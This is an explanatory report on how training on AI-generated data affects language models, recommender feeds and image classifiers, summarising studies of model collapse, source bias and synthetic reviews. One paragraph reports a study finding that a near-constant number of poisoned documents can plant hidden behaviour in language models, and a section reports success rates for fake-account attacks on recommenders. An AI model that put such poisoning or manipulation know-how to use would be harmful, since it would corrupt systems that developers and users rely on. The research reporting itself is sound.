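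Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the alternative by training sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Over five generations, the models' loss on held-out stories rose under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. To check whether the growing training set explained the difference, they also tried replacement with more synthetic data in each generation. The models still got worse, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether a model can stay close to its starting data, whatever their origin.

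Their results for images were less reassuring. They trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. The error rose more slowly under accumulation than under replacement, but it did not level off over the generations they ran. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. They also mention an earlier experiment in which another group used a different generator and a much smaller dataset, and quality fell quickly even under accumulation.

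Kazdan and colleagues re-examined three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse: bell curves, smooth curves fitted to scattered points, and fine-tuned language models. The language models were Google's Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 12,500 instructions paired with answers. In all three settings, models collapsed when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the earlier data. Six of the paper's seven authors had also worked on the earlier accumulation study, so it is not an independent replication.

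An accumulated file eventually becomes too large to train on in full. Kazdan and colleagues therefore also tested keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. Losses were between those for accumulation and replacement, and typically levelled off. In the Mill Street example, this method gives an error variance of roughly 0.03σ² at generation 50, about twice that of full accumulation.

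They also found that a small amount of synthetic data reduced the loss when real data were scarce, but any amount increased it when real data were ample.

The ceiling on error under accumulation also depends on the errors averaging out. Suppose each Tarnbridge model makes floods one centimetre too deep, perhaps because dramatic reports are easier to imitate. Under accumulation, the new batch at generation t moves the average by 1/t of a centimetre, always in the same direction. These shifts total 3.5 centimetres by generation 50, compared with 49 under replacement, and the total keeps growing without limit. A consistent bias like this could explain why some image generators got worse even though the original photographs stayed in the training set. In their experiment on faces, Alemohammad and colleagues kept a growing pool of synthetic images alongside the real ones, which is close to accumulation.

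### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theory, reserve "collapse" for error that grows without limit. Alemohammad and colleagues say a sequence of models has gone MAD (Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease) if its expected distance from the real data grows with each generation, even if that distance has a limit. The accumulated Mill Street file meets the second definition but not the first.

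In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) compare a model's error with the error it would have had after training on the same amount of real data. By that measure, accumulation looks worse than replacement in the Mill Street example. The 5,000 accumulated readings give an error variance 81 times that of 5,000 real ones, while the 100 readings left under replacement give one 50 times that of 100 real ones. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as convergence to a single token, and calls training only on the last model's output a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

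| What counts as collapse | Mill Street under replacement | Mill Street under accumulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error grows without limit (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Error grows with each generation (Alemohammad and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in ever smaller steps |
| Error far above that from the same amount of real data (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, 50 times | Yes, 81 times |
| Output narrows to a single value (*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*) | Yes, if the model also estimates the variance | No |

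*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating the decline, so that error levels off above that of the first model, from preventing it, so that later models are at least as good as the first. It reports that no published method had prevented the decline in a closed loop without outside knowledge. The data-processing inequality would lead one to expect this. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* adds an outside verifier, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) gives real and synthetic data different weights. Both approaches need information beyond what an unlabelled file provides.

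Dohmatob and colleagues found what they call strong collapse when only 0.1% of the training data was synthetic, according to the survey in Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also states that even a small proportion can cause collapse. These findings appear at first to contradict the accumulation experiments, in which models deteriorated little even as the synthetic share approached 100%.

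The two findings are compatible because strong collapse means that error stops falling as the training set grows, and a fixed share of fabricated data imposes the same limit. If 0.1% of all Mill Street readings come from a faulty model whose average is off by one standard deviation, the limit is negligible for a file of 1,000 readings but becomes significant at about a million. The effect is larger in the accumulated file. As that file grew from 100 readings to 5,000, its error variance rose from 0.010σ² to 0.016σ², whereas 5,000 real readings would have reduced it to 0.0002σ².

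The theorems on collapse assume that each generation discards the old data and trains on a limited number of new items. The theorems on accumulation assume that the original data stay in the training set, that errors average out and that the truth does not change. Strong collapse requires the synthetic share to stay constant as the training set grows. These results are compatible, and how much a developer should worry depends on which assumptions fit their data.

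None of them covers someone who writes documents to do harm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting a hidden behaviour took about the same number of malicious documents whether the training set held 6 billion or 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents can therefore matter more than their share of the training set.

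### Models that learn from one another

A model trained on data from the open web learns from the output of many other models as well as its own. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network, in which an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. A source that never changes, such as a supply of real data, has no arrows pointing to it.

In this framework, a model is safe if all its training data can be traced back to a stable source. It collapses if any of that data comes, directly or through other models, from a model with no such link. Suppose that Tarnbridge's council trains model A on gauge readings, and a newspaper trains model B entirely on A's output. B's error stays under control because A keeps training on gauge readings. A hobbyist's model C trains only on its own output and collapses. If an insurer trains model D on equal parts gauge readings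 and C's output, D also collapses, even though half its data is real.

In the Mill Street example, C's error variance is about 0.50σ² after 50 generations. Half of D's data come from C, so D inherits half of C's error and therefore a quarter of its variance, about 0.12σ². D will drift further as C does.

Wu and colleagues prove their condition for linear regression and, in the limit of large samples, for a broad class of other statistical models. They assume that all the models are meant to learn the same fixed distribution. The condition also describes only the long run, so a weak link to a collapsing model might do little harm for many generations. But the example of D shows that a developer cannot rule out collapse just because a training set contains real data.

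Models that learn repeatedly from generated data do not always get worse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a theoretical model in which generations of learners settle on a stable, structured dataset. According to the paper, the theory would have to cover nonlinear networks, which modern AI systems use, before its optimistic conclusion could apply more widely.

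### Fluent text with wrong facts

Most of these language experiments measure loss or perplexity, which are averages over all tokens. Common words and grammar account for much of any text, so a model could lose many rare facts with little effect on the average. The children's stories also contain few facts to check, because they are fiction.

The average can hide failures in individual outputs, as one sample from Shumailov and colleagues shows. They gave their models a passage about who designed medieval church towers. The first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about church architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours, though its grammar was still mostly sound.

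*SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic data in training sets, starts from earlier experiments in which language models stayed fluent but began getting facts wrong. The Chapel Lane arithmetic may explain why. Thousands of sentences in a collection may share a grammatical pattern, so the next sample will almost certainly include some of them, but a fact that appears only three times has about a 5% chance of vanishing in a single generation.

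Some recent experiments come closer to how developers update models. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues built collapsebench, a set of tools for running the whole cycle of generating data, selecting it and training on it. They used it to study continual pretraining, in which developers further train an existing model on a large body of text. Accuracy fell consistently over repeated rounds when the synthetic share was high. Selecting the synthetic text more carefully, as developers do, reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

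*SIGMA* (2026) isolates the effect of the training data. Its experiments ran for 50 generations on 1,000 short passages of technical text. In one version, every generation restarted from the same base model, so only the training text could carry errors forward. The output still became slightly less varied over time. Restarting from a clean model would therefore not protect a developer if the training text kept getting worse.

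All of these experiments were controlled, and most used models much smaller than those in public use. Larger models may not be more resistant to collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse. None of this establishes that any deployed chatbot has lost facts this way.

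### Old data and new events

A great attraction of accumulation is that engineers don't need to know which items are synthetic, because they keep everything. But the old data protect a model only as long as they remain true.

Suppose that after generation 50 the council builds a flood wall, which lowers the average depth on Mill Street by 20 centimetres. Each later generation adds ten new gauge readings and 90 readings from the latest model, all unlabelled. After another 50 generations, the model's estimate is still about 18.7 centimetres too high, because the file already held 5,000 readings from before the wall and nine-tenths of each new batch repeats what the model learned from them. Reducing the error to 10 centimetres would take more than 50,000 generations.

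If the engineers replaced the file with the same mixture each time, the error would halve within seven generations, but the estimate would vary more between generations. Accumulation makes a model stable by giving new data little weight, whether they are right or wrong. Even if all 100 new readings came from the gauge, the error would take 50 generations to halve.

The engineers cannot remove the generated readings by discarding everything dated before the wall, because those readings carry this year's date but reflect the depths of earlier years.

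Text written before a particular event cannot show whether it happened. To learn whether Mill Street flooded last Tuesday, a model needs pages written since then, and those come from the newest part of the web, where synthetic text is most common.

The share of the whole collection that is contaminated can therefore be a poor guide to how reliable it is on a particular question. Suppose that the Tarnbridge collection has 1,000 genuine older pages and 12 about Tuesday, of which nine repeat the claim in the fabricated video. Less than 1% of the collection is false, but three-quarters of the pages about Tuesday are. Shumailov and colleagues accordingly say that developers must keep access to the original data and have a continuing supply of new data that language models did not generate.

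## How do recommender systems fail when synthetic content spreads?

In video feeds and news apps, recommender systems choose a few items for each person, mostly recent ones, from a large and changing stock. A recommender can make a fabricated video popular while working as designed, because it learns from people's reactions, and people react to a video whether or not the events in it happened.

### How a feed learns from clicks

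Suppose a Tarnbridge resident opens a video app. The recommender first narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, using quick tests such as where she lives and what similar users have watched. A ranking model then predicts how she would react to each candidate, and the app shows her the videos with the highest predicted engagement. The app logs which ones she watches, likes and shares. Engineers later retrain the ranking model on these logs, so her reactions to one feed help determine the next.

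Engagement is often a weighted sum of reactions. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulate a feed and measure engagement with an item as

clicks + likes + 2 × comments + 3 × shares

Suppose the Tarnbridge app ranks videos by this sum. Of every 100 people who see the fabricated flood video, 30 click on it, 5 like it, 4 comment and 6 share it, for a score of 61. The council posts a clip of the river gauge at its normal level, which gets 8 clicks, 1 like, 1 comment and 1 share per 100 viewers, for a score of 14. A ranking model that predicts both scores perfectly will put the fabricated video first.

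In the training expression, (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), each answer yᵢ is now a viewer's reaction. Whether Mill Street flooded can affect the ranking only if it affects how people react, and most viewers cannot see the street for themselves. Viewers who know the video is fake may still raise its score by saying so in a comment, because that comment counts as much as any other.

The model will pass a test on logs that engineers held back from training, because it predicts clicks well. A platform can subtract points from videos that fact-checkers have rejected, but someone has to check them first. The log also contains no reactions to videos that the app never showed. Once the gauge clip drops out of the feed, the next model is trained without new evidence that anyone wanted to see it.

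### Synthetic items, descriptions and behaviour

In this example the video is synthetic but the audience is real, so the log accurately records what people did.

Recommenders also learn from text about an item, such as its caption or reviews. A chatbot may write the reviews for a real hotel with real guests. If those reviews are inaccurate, the recommender will match the hotel with the wrong people, even if users' clicks are genuine.

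Fabricators can also fake the audience. If they run 500 accounts that all watch a clip to the end, the viewing log is no longer an accurate record of what the public did, even if the clip is genuine.

These cases need different remedies. After the flood video is deleted, the clicks it collected remain, and a model trained on them may keep recommending flood videos to the people who watched it. Deleting fake accounts does nothing about a fabricated video that real people enjoy.

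### Source bias

A synthetic item can rank higher than a human-made one before anyone has reacted to it. Many search engines and recommenders use a text encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They rank an item higher when its numbers are close to those of a search query or of items the person chose before. Source bias is the tendency of such a model to rank machine-made items above human-made items with the same meaning.

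According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026), Dai and colleagues found that text search models ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and named this effect in 2024. The paper also cites Xu and colleagues, who reported the same effect for AI-generated images that year, and Gao and colleagues, who reported it for AI-generated videos in 2025.

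To measure source bias in text, researchers have a language model rewrite every human passage in a collection, and then search the originals and rewrites together. They score the resulting list with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as relevant passages move towards the top. They calculate it once with only the human passages counted as relevant (H) and once with only the rewrites (L). The measure of bias is

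Relative Δ = 200 × (H − L) / (H + L)

It is positive when human passages rank higher, negative when rewrites do, and always between −200 and +200. (Xion and Nejdl print the formula with 100 in place of 200, but their figures use 200.)

Earlier studies had tested search models only after training. Xion and Nejdl noticed that the models in the original finding had all trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions and passages from 2016, so they tested several models at different stages. Contriever, which first learns from plain text without labelled questions, ranked human passages higher at that stage but ranked machine rewrites higher after training on MS MARCO.

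The table gives Contriever's Relative Δ for the top-ranked result on two collections. SciFact contains scientific claims, and NQ320K contains questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Contriever's further training | SciFact | NQ320K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human passages from the same collection | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Machine rewrites of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

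The reversal on SciFact could partly be due to chance, because the test has only 300 queries. Before MS MARCO training, the top result was the right human passage for 83 queries and the right rewrite for 68. After training, the counts were 72 and 93. NQ320K is better evidence because it shows the same reversal with 7,830 test queries.

Xion and Nejdl trained four models on MS MARCO and tested each on two collections. In three of the eight cases, training moved the ranking towards human text, although they conclude that it consistently shifts rankings towards machine text. Machine rewrites still had the advantage in seven cases after training, up from four before. Two of the most extreme results come from models that had become very poor at the task, ranking the right human passage first for only nine of 300 queries.

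Still, the finding shows that source bias is not built into every model of this kind. It also makes the cause harder to explain, since people wrote the passages in MS MARCO long before chatbots. One earlier theory was that machine text ranks higher because it is more predictable (lower in perplexity). Xion and Nejdl tested this by comparing each human passage with its rewrite. If the theory were right, the model would usually have given the more predictable passage the higher relevance score. This happened about half the time, as it would by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for the original Contriever on SciFact.

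In another of their experiments, they trained the models on machine rewrites, and the rewrites had the advantage in seven of the eight cases. A search company that trains on recent web pages without knowing which ones were written by machines could therefore create this bias by accident.

Source bias concerns how a text was written, so it can favour true and false passages alike.

### What synthetic reviews do to predictions

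Synthetic descriptions can also make a recommender less accurate at predicting people's tastes. Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, measured this with 56,593 TripAdvisor hotel reviews from 2002 to 2012, before chatbots could have written them. A language model produced two synthetic versions of each review, one by polishing the guest's text and the other from only the guest's star ratings and facts about the hotel.

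The researchers then trained a recommender to predict how many stars a guest would give a hotel, using earlier reviews by that guest and of that hotel. They tested it on each guest's latest real rating.

| Reviews used in training and testing | Typical error, in stars |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.154 |
| Human | 1.014 |
| Polished by a language model | 1.029 |
| Written by a language model from ratings | 1.052 |

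The recommender did worse with synthetic reviews than with human ones, but much better than with none. Without reviews, it received only the identities of guests and hotels and the overall star ratings. The synthetic reviews also reflected separate ratings for things like cleanliness and service, so they could pass on information it otherwise lacked. The result is therefore consistent with the rule that generated text adds no information to its source.

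However, some of what guests wrote was lost. The human reviews contained about 193,000 different words, the polished ones 103,000 and those written from ratings 18,000. In a sample of 1,000, a classifier found 22 dominant emotions in the human reviews and only nine in those written from ratings.

Ziv and colleagues also trained the recommender on one kind of review and tested it on another. In this experiment, the damage came from the training data. When the recommender had trained on human reviews, replacing the guests' past reviews with fully synthetic ones at the test stage did no harm, and the error was 1.011. When it had trained on synthetic reviews, the error was 1.041 even with human reviews at the test stage.

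The study was an offline test on real ratings, with no simulated guests or feedback loop. It is close to a best case because every synthetic review was based on the ratings of someone who had stayed at the hotel. The study did not test reviews fabricated by people who had never been there, which would lack that basis.

### When exposure becomes supply

A small ranking advantage matters much more if creators respond to it, because their response creates a feedback loop. When flood videos do well, people make more of them, so they make up a larger share of the next set of videos the system ranks.

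Suppose that 1% of the candidates in Tarnbridge's video feed are synthetic, so the odds that a candidate is synthetic are 1 to 99. The ranking model doubles those odds, which makes the synthetic share of what people see 2 in 101, or about 2%. Creators then copy whatever people saw, so that the next round's candidates have the same mix as the last round's feed. If the ranking model multiplies the odds by w each time, then the odds in the feed at round t are

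wᵗ × (1/99)

Synthetic videos make up more than half of the feed once wᵗ exceeds 99. With w = 2, this happens in the seventh round, because 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128.

| Round | Odds doubled | Odds multiplied by 1.3 | No advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 2.2% | 1% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 1% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 6.0% | 1% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 12.2% | 1% |
| 18 | Over 99.9% | 53.2% | 1% |

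In the SciFact test after MS MARCO training, rewrites had 93 top results and human passages had 72, which is roughly a multiplier of 1.3. Nobody has shown that this figure applies to video feeds, but even with a modest advantage, synthetic content can take over if the feedback loop runs for long enough.

The synthetic share grows here only if the ranking model favours synthetic videos and creators respond to what people see. If creators ignored what people saw, the synthetic share of the feed would stay at 2%, however often the ranking model doubled the odds. Without the ranking advantage, it would stay at 1%. Growth is also slower when fewer candidates are replaced. If only a tenth are replaced in each round and the ranking model doubles the odds, synthetic videos take about 45 rounds to pass half of the feed.

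Synthetic videos can multiply even if the ranking model doesn't favour them, because they are cheap to make. In that case, their share of the feed rises only as fast as their share of the videos the model has to rank.

### A loop with simulated shoppers

In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) built a loop of this kind around online shopping. They used the histories of 11,000 to 18,000 shoppers in each of three categories (health, beauty and sports) and had language models rewrite the product descriptions. Human judges did not find the rewrites better than the originals.

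The experiment had three phases. In the first, where human descriptions dominate, the researchers trained four recommenders on human descriptions only and then had them rank a mixture of originals and rewrites. They tested ChatGPT's rewrites with every combination of the four recommenders, two text encoders and three categories, and the rewrites ranked higher than the originals in 21 of the 24.

In the second phase, the two kinds coexist. The researchers replaced a growing share of each shopper's past purchases, from none to all, with the rewritten versions, without retraining the recommenders. The more rewrites a history contained, the higher the recommenders ranked other rewrites.

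Rewrites take over in the third phase, in which the recommenders also train on simulated clicks, for ten rounds. The chance that a simulated shopper looks at the item in position k is

(1/k)^η

where η sets how strongly shoppers favour the top of the list. When η is 1, they look at the second item half as often as the first. When η is 10, they look at it about a thousandth as often, and when η is infinite they never look past the first.

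| Recommender | Relative Δ, η = 1 | Relative Δ, η = 10 | Relative Δ, η infinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT4Rec | −33.4 | −100.5 | −106.6 |
| SASRec | −25.1 | −126.9 | −128.4 |
| GRU4Rec | −3.0 | −117.5 | −120.0 |
| LRURec | −14.0 | −66.6 | −112.2 |

A Relative Δ of −120 means that the rewrites' ranking score is four times that of the originals. But these dramatic figures require shoppers who almost never look at the second item. Real shoppers do scroll, so the column for η = 1 is probably closer to ordinary browsing, and there the loop seems to have done little. Before any retraining, the four recommenders' averages across the three categories ranged from about −9 to −36, much the same as after ten rounds. (The comparison is rough, because the loop experiment divided the data differently.)

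The simulated clicks are another weakness because the recommender being tested also determines which products the simulated shoppers find relevant. The loop therefore feeds the recommender's own scores back to it as if they were real shoppers' preferences. Real shoppers might ignore a badly matched product at the top of the list, and their clicks would correct the ranking. The experiment shows that a loop can amplify source bias under strong assumptions, but it does not measure how fast this happens in a real shop.

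A 2025 revision of the paper adds that recommendations can also become less accurate once AI content dominates.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not require knowing who wrote what. A language model rewrites every description, whatever its origin, and training penalises the recommender for any difference between its scores for the two versions:

|score(rewrite) − score(original)|

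A similar penalty applies when rewrites replace the items in a shopper's history. With both penalties, the average size of Relative Δ over the loop ranged from 6 to 22 across recommenders. Without the first penalty, it was about 26 for one recommender and over 120 for the other three. Ranking performance changed little or improved.

This would help human writers compete on equal terms with a chatbot, but it would not help Tarnbridge, because a recommender that gives two versions of a false flood report the same score can still put both at the top of the feed.

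### Fake audiences

Li, Shao and Lyu simulated a recommender system that received fabricated user behaviour. Their main experiments had 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, including 40 targets that a group of coordinated accounts tried to promote. The accounts concentrated on the same targets in short bursts, while the recommender updated its rankings over 30 steps. The researchers compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the attack and measured how much the attack increased the targets' share of ordinary users' recommendations.

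The attack did not help its targets when recommendations were random. When the recommender ranked items by popularity, the targets gained 47 percentage points on data from the music service LastFM, 14 on film ratings and 2.6 on news. When it combined popularity with personal taste and other signals, the gains were 39, 16 and 8 points. The effect of the same fake activity can therefore range from very small to very large, depending on how the recommender ranks items and how people use the service.

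A fixed number of fake actions had less effect when there were more real users, at least on the music data. A simulation with 200 users may therefore overstate what the same fake accounts could do on a large platform, although an attacker could create more accounts.

In a separate test, the researchers added fake profiles to a set of film ratings to promote one obscure film. Without them, the film never reached the top 20 recommendations. At an injection rate of 20%, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. The recommender's accuracy on held-back ratings was 0.0701 in both cases, so an engineer watching only that figure would have missed the attack.

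The fake profiles in this test also rated popular films, which linked them to real users with similar tastes. In a larger test with nine films, profiles that rated only the target had almost no effect. Profiles that also rated popular films had almost no effect at injection rates up to 15%, but at 25% they raised the targets' share of ordinary users' recommendations by about 3.5 percentage points.

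Penalising items whose activity came from synchronised accounts reduced the targets' gains in every main setting where the researchers tried it. Making the recommendations more varied did not, and on average slightly helped the attackers. However, the recommender in the simulation had perfect information about which activity was synchronised. In Tarnbridge, hundreds of real residents might share a genuine flood warning within the same ten minutes, and a real detector could mistake them for an attack.

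The study isolates the effect of false clicks. The promoted items did not need to be synthetic, so the results don't show whether AI-made videos spread more easily than others.

### A recommender that writes its own headlines

Some newer recommenders generate the title of the next item word by word, as a chatbot would, instead of choosing from a list of candidates. They can therefore produce synthetic items themselves.

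Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 20 million real browsing sessions from Nikkei Online, a Japanese news service. Given the headline of one article, the model had to write the headline that the reader would open next. Ishihara tested it on 193,815 headlines. The articles that readers had most often opened next had 101,026 different headlines, but the model produced only 20,689 different ones.

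The model had memorised some popular headlines and repeated them for unrelated articles. One of them, a garbled version of a real headline about the brain and decision-making, came up 25,840 times, or for about 13% of the headlines in the test. Headlines that appeared more often in the logs were more likely to be reproduced nearly word for word, and the model tended to produce them for more articles. Both correlations were moderate, between 0.20 and 0.33.

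To test whether repetition caused the narrowing and was not just correlated with it, Ishihara trained a second model on sessions in which no target headline appeared twice. This model produced 39,479 different headlines, almost twice as many as the first, but matched the readers' most common choice only 81 times, compared with 2,461 for the first. Its training set was also about a hundred times smaller, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of removing repetition from the effect of using less data.

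The readers and articles were real, and the model never served a live audience. If it had, clicks on its suggestions could have entered the next training set and made the same headlines even more common. Fake accounts could start the same process by opening one article thousands of times, although Ishihara did not test this.

### What new accounts see

The most direct evidence from outside the laboratory is a count of what platforms show new users. Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and examined the first 500 videos in its feed. It classed 294, or 59%, as "AI slop", according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. The figure was about 21% for YouTube Shorts recommended to a new account.

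Kapwing's term covers videos with obviously AI-generated pictures, and low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices. People sorted the videos by hand, so another team might classify some of them differently. The Next Web points out that Kapwing has a commercial interest in videos made by humans.

All five hundred videos came from one account, and a second account opened in another country or on another day might have received a very different feed. The figures also describe what a platform shows before it has learned anything about the user, so they do not indicate what long-standing users see.

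Kapwing separately examined 10,742 TikTok videos under popular tags in 20 categories. The share it classed as slop varied widely by category: 57% of children's videos, about 35% of those on science and education, and under 2% of those on fitness, music or fashion.

The 59% is the synthetic share of the videos shown, which is not enough to tell whether TikTok's ranking favours synthetic videos. If 59% of the candidate videos were also synthetic, the ranking would be neutral. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see the candidates to count them by the same rules. Google Search may favour human-written articles, since the marketing agency that counted online articles found a much smaller AI share among those ranking in search than among new articles.

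The counts are also not evidence that either platform's recommender has become less accurate, because Kapwing did not compare the recommenders' predictions with what users wanted, or the videos' claims with the facts. The reviewers looked for obviously synthetic videos, so they would probably have counted a realistic synthetic clip of brown water on Mill Street as human-made.

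## How do image and video models fail?

The Tarnbridge traffic-control program can correctly recognise a flooded street in the fabricated video and still close a dry road, because recognising what an image shows does not verify that the scene occurred.

A program can recognise what a picture shows from the picture alone, and anyone can check the answer by looking again. Verifying that the picture is genuine depends on where the file came from, because no program can tell a perfect forgery from a genuine record by content alone, as with the entries in the council's web form. Most forgeries are imperfect and may contain traces of the generator or details that conflict with known facts, but a program can recognise a flooded street without checking for either.

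*WorldFact-Bench* (2026) is a collection of images for testing verification. It takes photographs in which a particular fact has been verified and edits one detail in each so that the picture conflicts with that fact. A model sees one picture at a time, without the other version or any reference material, and must answer "Real" or "Fake". The originals are in the test too, so a model cannot do well by answering "Fake" every time. But the test relies on stable facts and rules, which cannot rule out water on Mill Street last Tuesday, so a model could pass and still accept the Tarnbridge video.

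### Generated pictures in a training set

Synthetic images in a model's training set can also make it worse at recognition. In *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022) tested this on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, to generate pictures for each category from prompts such as "A photo of African elephant". They then replaced some or all of the real training photographs with these pictures, trained classifiers on the result and tested them on real photographs.

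Replacing photographs could do harm simply because the new pictures come from a different source. To control for this, the researchers repeated the experiment with real photographs that Google and Flickr returned for the category names. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, one of their classifiers.

| Share of ImageNet photographs replaced | By generated images | By other real photographs |
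| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| All | 15.7% | 61.3% |

Replacing 80% of the original photographs with generated images lowered accuracy by about ten points, and replacing them with real images from elsewhere lowered it by seven. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from removing the original photographs. When the researchers kept every photograph and added generated images until these made up 44% of the total, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The same classifier lost 3.1 points when generated images replaced 40% of the photographs.

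The generated images were much less varied than the real ones. The researchers estimated that the real training photographs covered 79% of the variety in the test photographs, while the generated images covered 34%. Some generated images also didn't match their category. ImageNet's "titi" is a monkey, but the word is also a name for people, plants and places, and the generator drew a mixture of these. More elaborate prompts raised the coverage to 45%, but a classifier trained only on those images still had an accuracy of just 18.6%.

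Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, asked whether sheer quantity could make up the difference. A classifier's loss on test images tends to fall with the number of training images, D, according to

loss ∝ (1/D)ᵏ

where a larger k means that extra images help more. If k were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the loss by about 7%. The group trained classifiers on up to 64 million generated images and tested them on real ImageNet photographs. The loss followed this rule up to about 4 million images. They tried 54 combinations of generator, prompt and settings, and even the best had a much smaller k than real photographs did. They attribute this mainly to categories that the generators could not draw properly, since more bad pictures of a category teach a classifier little about it. On drawings and sketches, which differ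 greatly from ImageNet's photographs, classifiers trained on large generated sets sometimes did better than those trained on photographs.

Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They had a real picture and a generated one for each caption. With 1 million captions, average accuracy on 15 sets of test images was 9.9% after training on the real pictures, 7.9% on the generated ones and 16.5% on both. With 371 million captions, the figures were 65.7%, 48.8% and 66.1%. The gain from adding generated pictures to real ones therefore shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 0.4 when real pictures were plentiful.

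Both studies used generators from 2023 or earlier, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to pictures made in 2026.

### Why the synthetic share predicts little

More recent experiments cover narrower tasks, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) trained a small model to find litter, starting from only 86 real photographs. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) trained a model to spot bubbles in laboratory images, varying the synthetic share of the training set while keeping its total at 2,240 images.

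*Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator of satellite and aerial images. It takes a plan of where each ship, aeroplane or tennis court should go and produces an image to match, so each image comes with labels.

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers trained on real chest X-rays with classifiers trained on synthetic ones. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) added 565,000 synthetic chest X-rays to 66,000 real ones.

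For litter and satellite images, the results below are mean average precision, which rises as a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. For X-rays, they are AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a disease than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Experiment | Synthetic share of training images | Test images | Real only → with synthetic |
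| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campus litter | 20%, added | Campus photographs | 0.691 → 0.633 |
| Laboratory bubbles | Up to 25%, replacing real | Real | Almost no change in accuracy |
| Laboratory bubbles | 50–75%, replacing real | Real | Small drop, to no less than 99.17% accuracy |
| Ye and colleagues | 50%, replacing real | Real satellite and aerial | 0.528 → 0.507 |
| Ye and colleagues | 100% | Real satellite and aerial | 0.528 → 0.457 |
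| Ye and colleagues | 75%, added | Real satellite and aerial | 0.528 → 0.548 |
| He and colleagues | 100% | 500 real X-rays | Down 0.13 for lung lesions, 0.08 for fractures |
| He and colleagues | 80%, added | Real X-rays | No consistent change |
| Moroianu and colleagues | 90%, added | X-rays from the original hospital | 0.772 → 0.770 |
| Moroianu and colleagues | 90%, added | NIH, one of four outside collections | 0.661 → 0.696 |

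Training data that was 20% synthetic did harm in one experiment, while data that was 90% synthetic helped in another. The results differ partly because some experiments added synthetic data to the real data and others replaced real data with it. In the satellite experiment, the same generator lowered the score when its pictures replaced half of the real ones and raised it when they were added to all of them. In the litter experiment, replacing half of the real photographs lowered the score to 0.370, but that figure comes from a single run. The 20% result is firmer because the researchers repeated it four times.

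In the successful experiments, the researchers also controlled what the synthetic images contained. Moroianu and colleagues wrote prompts for every combination of sex and four racial or ethnic groups, so groups that were rare in the real data became common in the synthetic data. They then used classifiers trained on other real X-rays to check each image against the age, sex and race in its prompt, but not the disease, and discarded 9.4% of prompts after repeated failures. Both this generator and the satellite one were built on Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a huge number of web images. They could therefore add information missing from the real training images, unlike a generator trained on those images alone.

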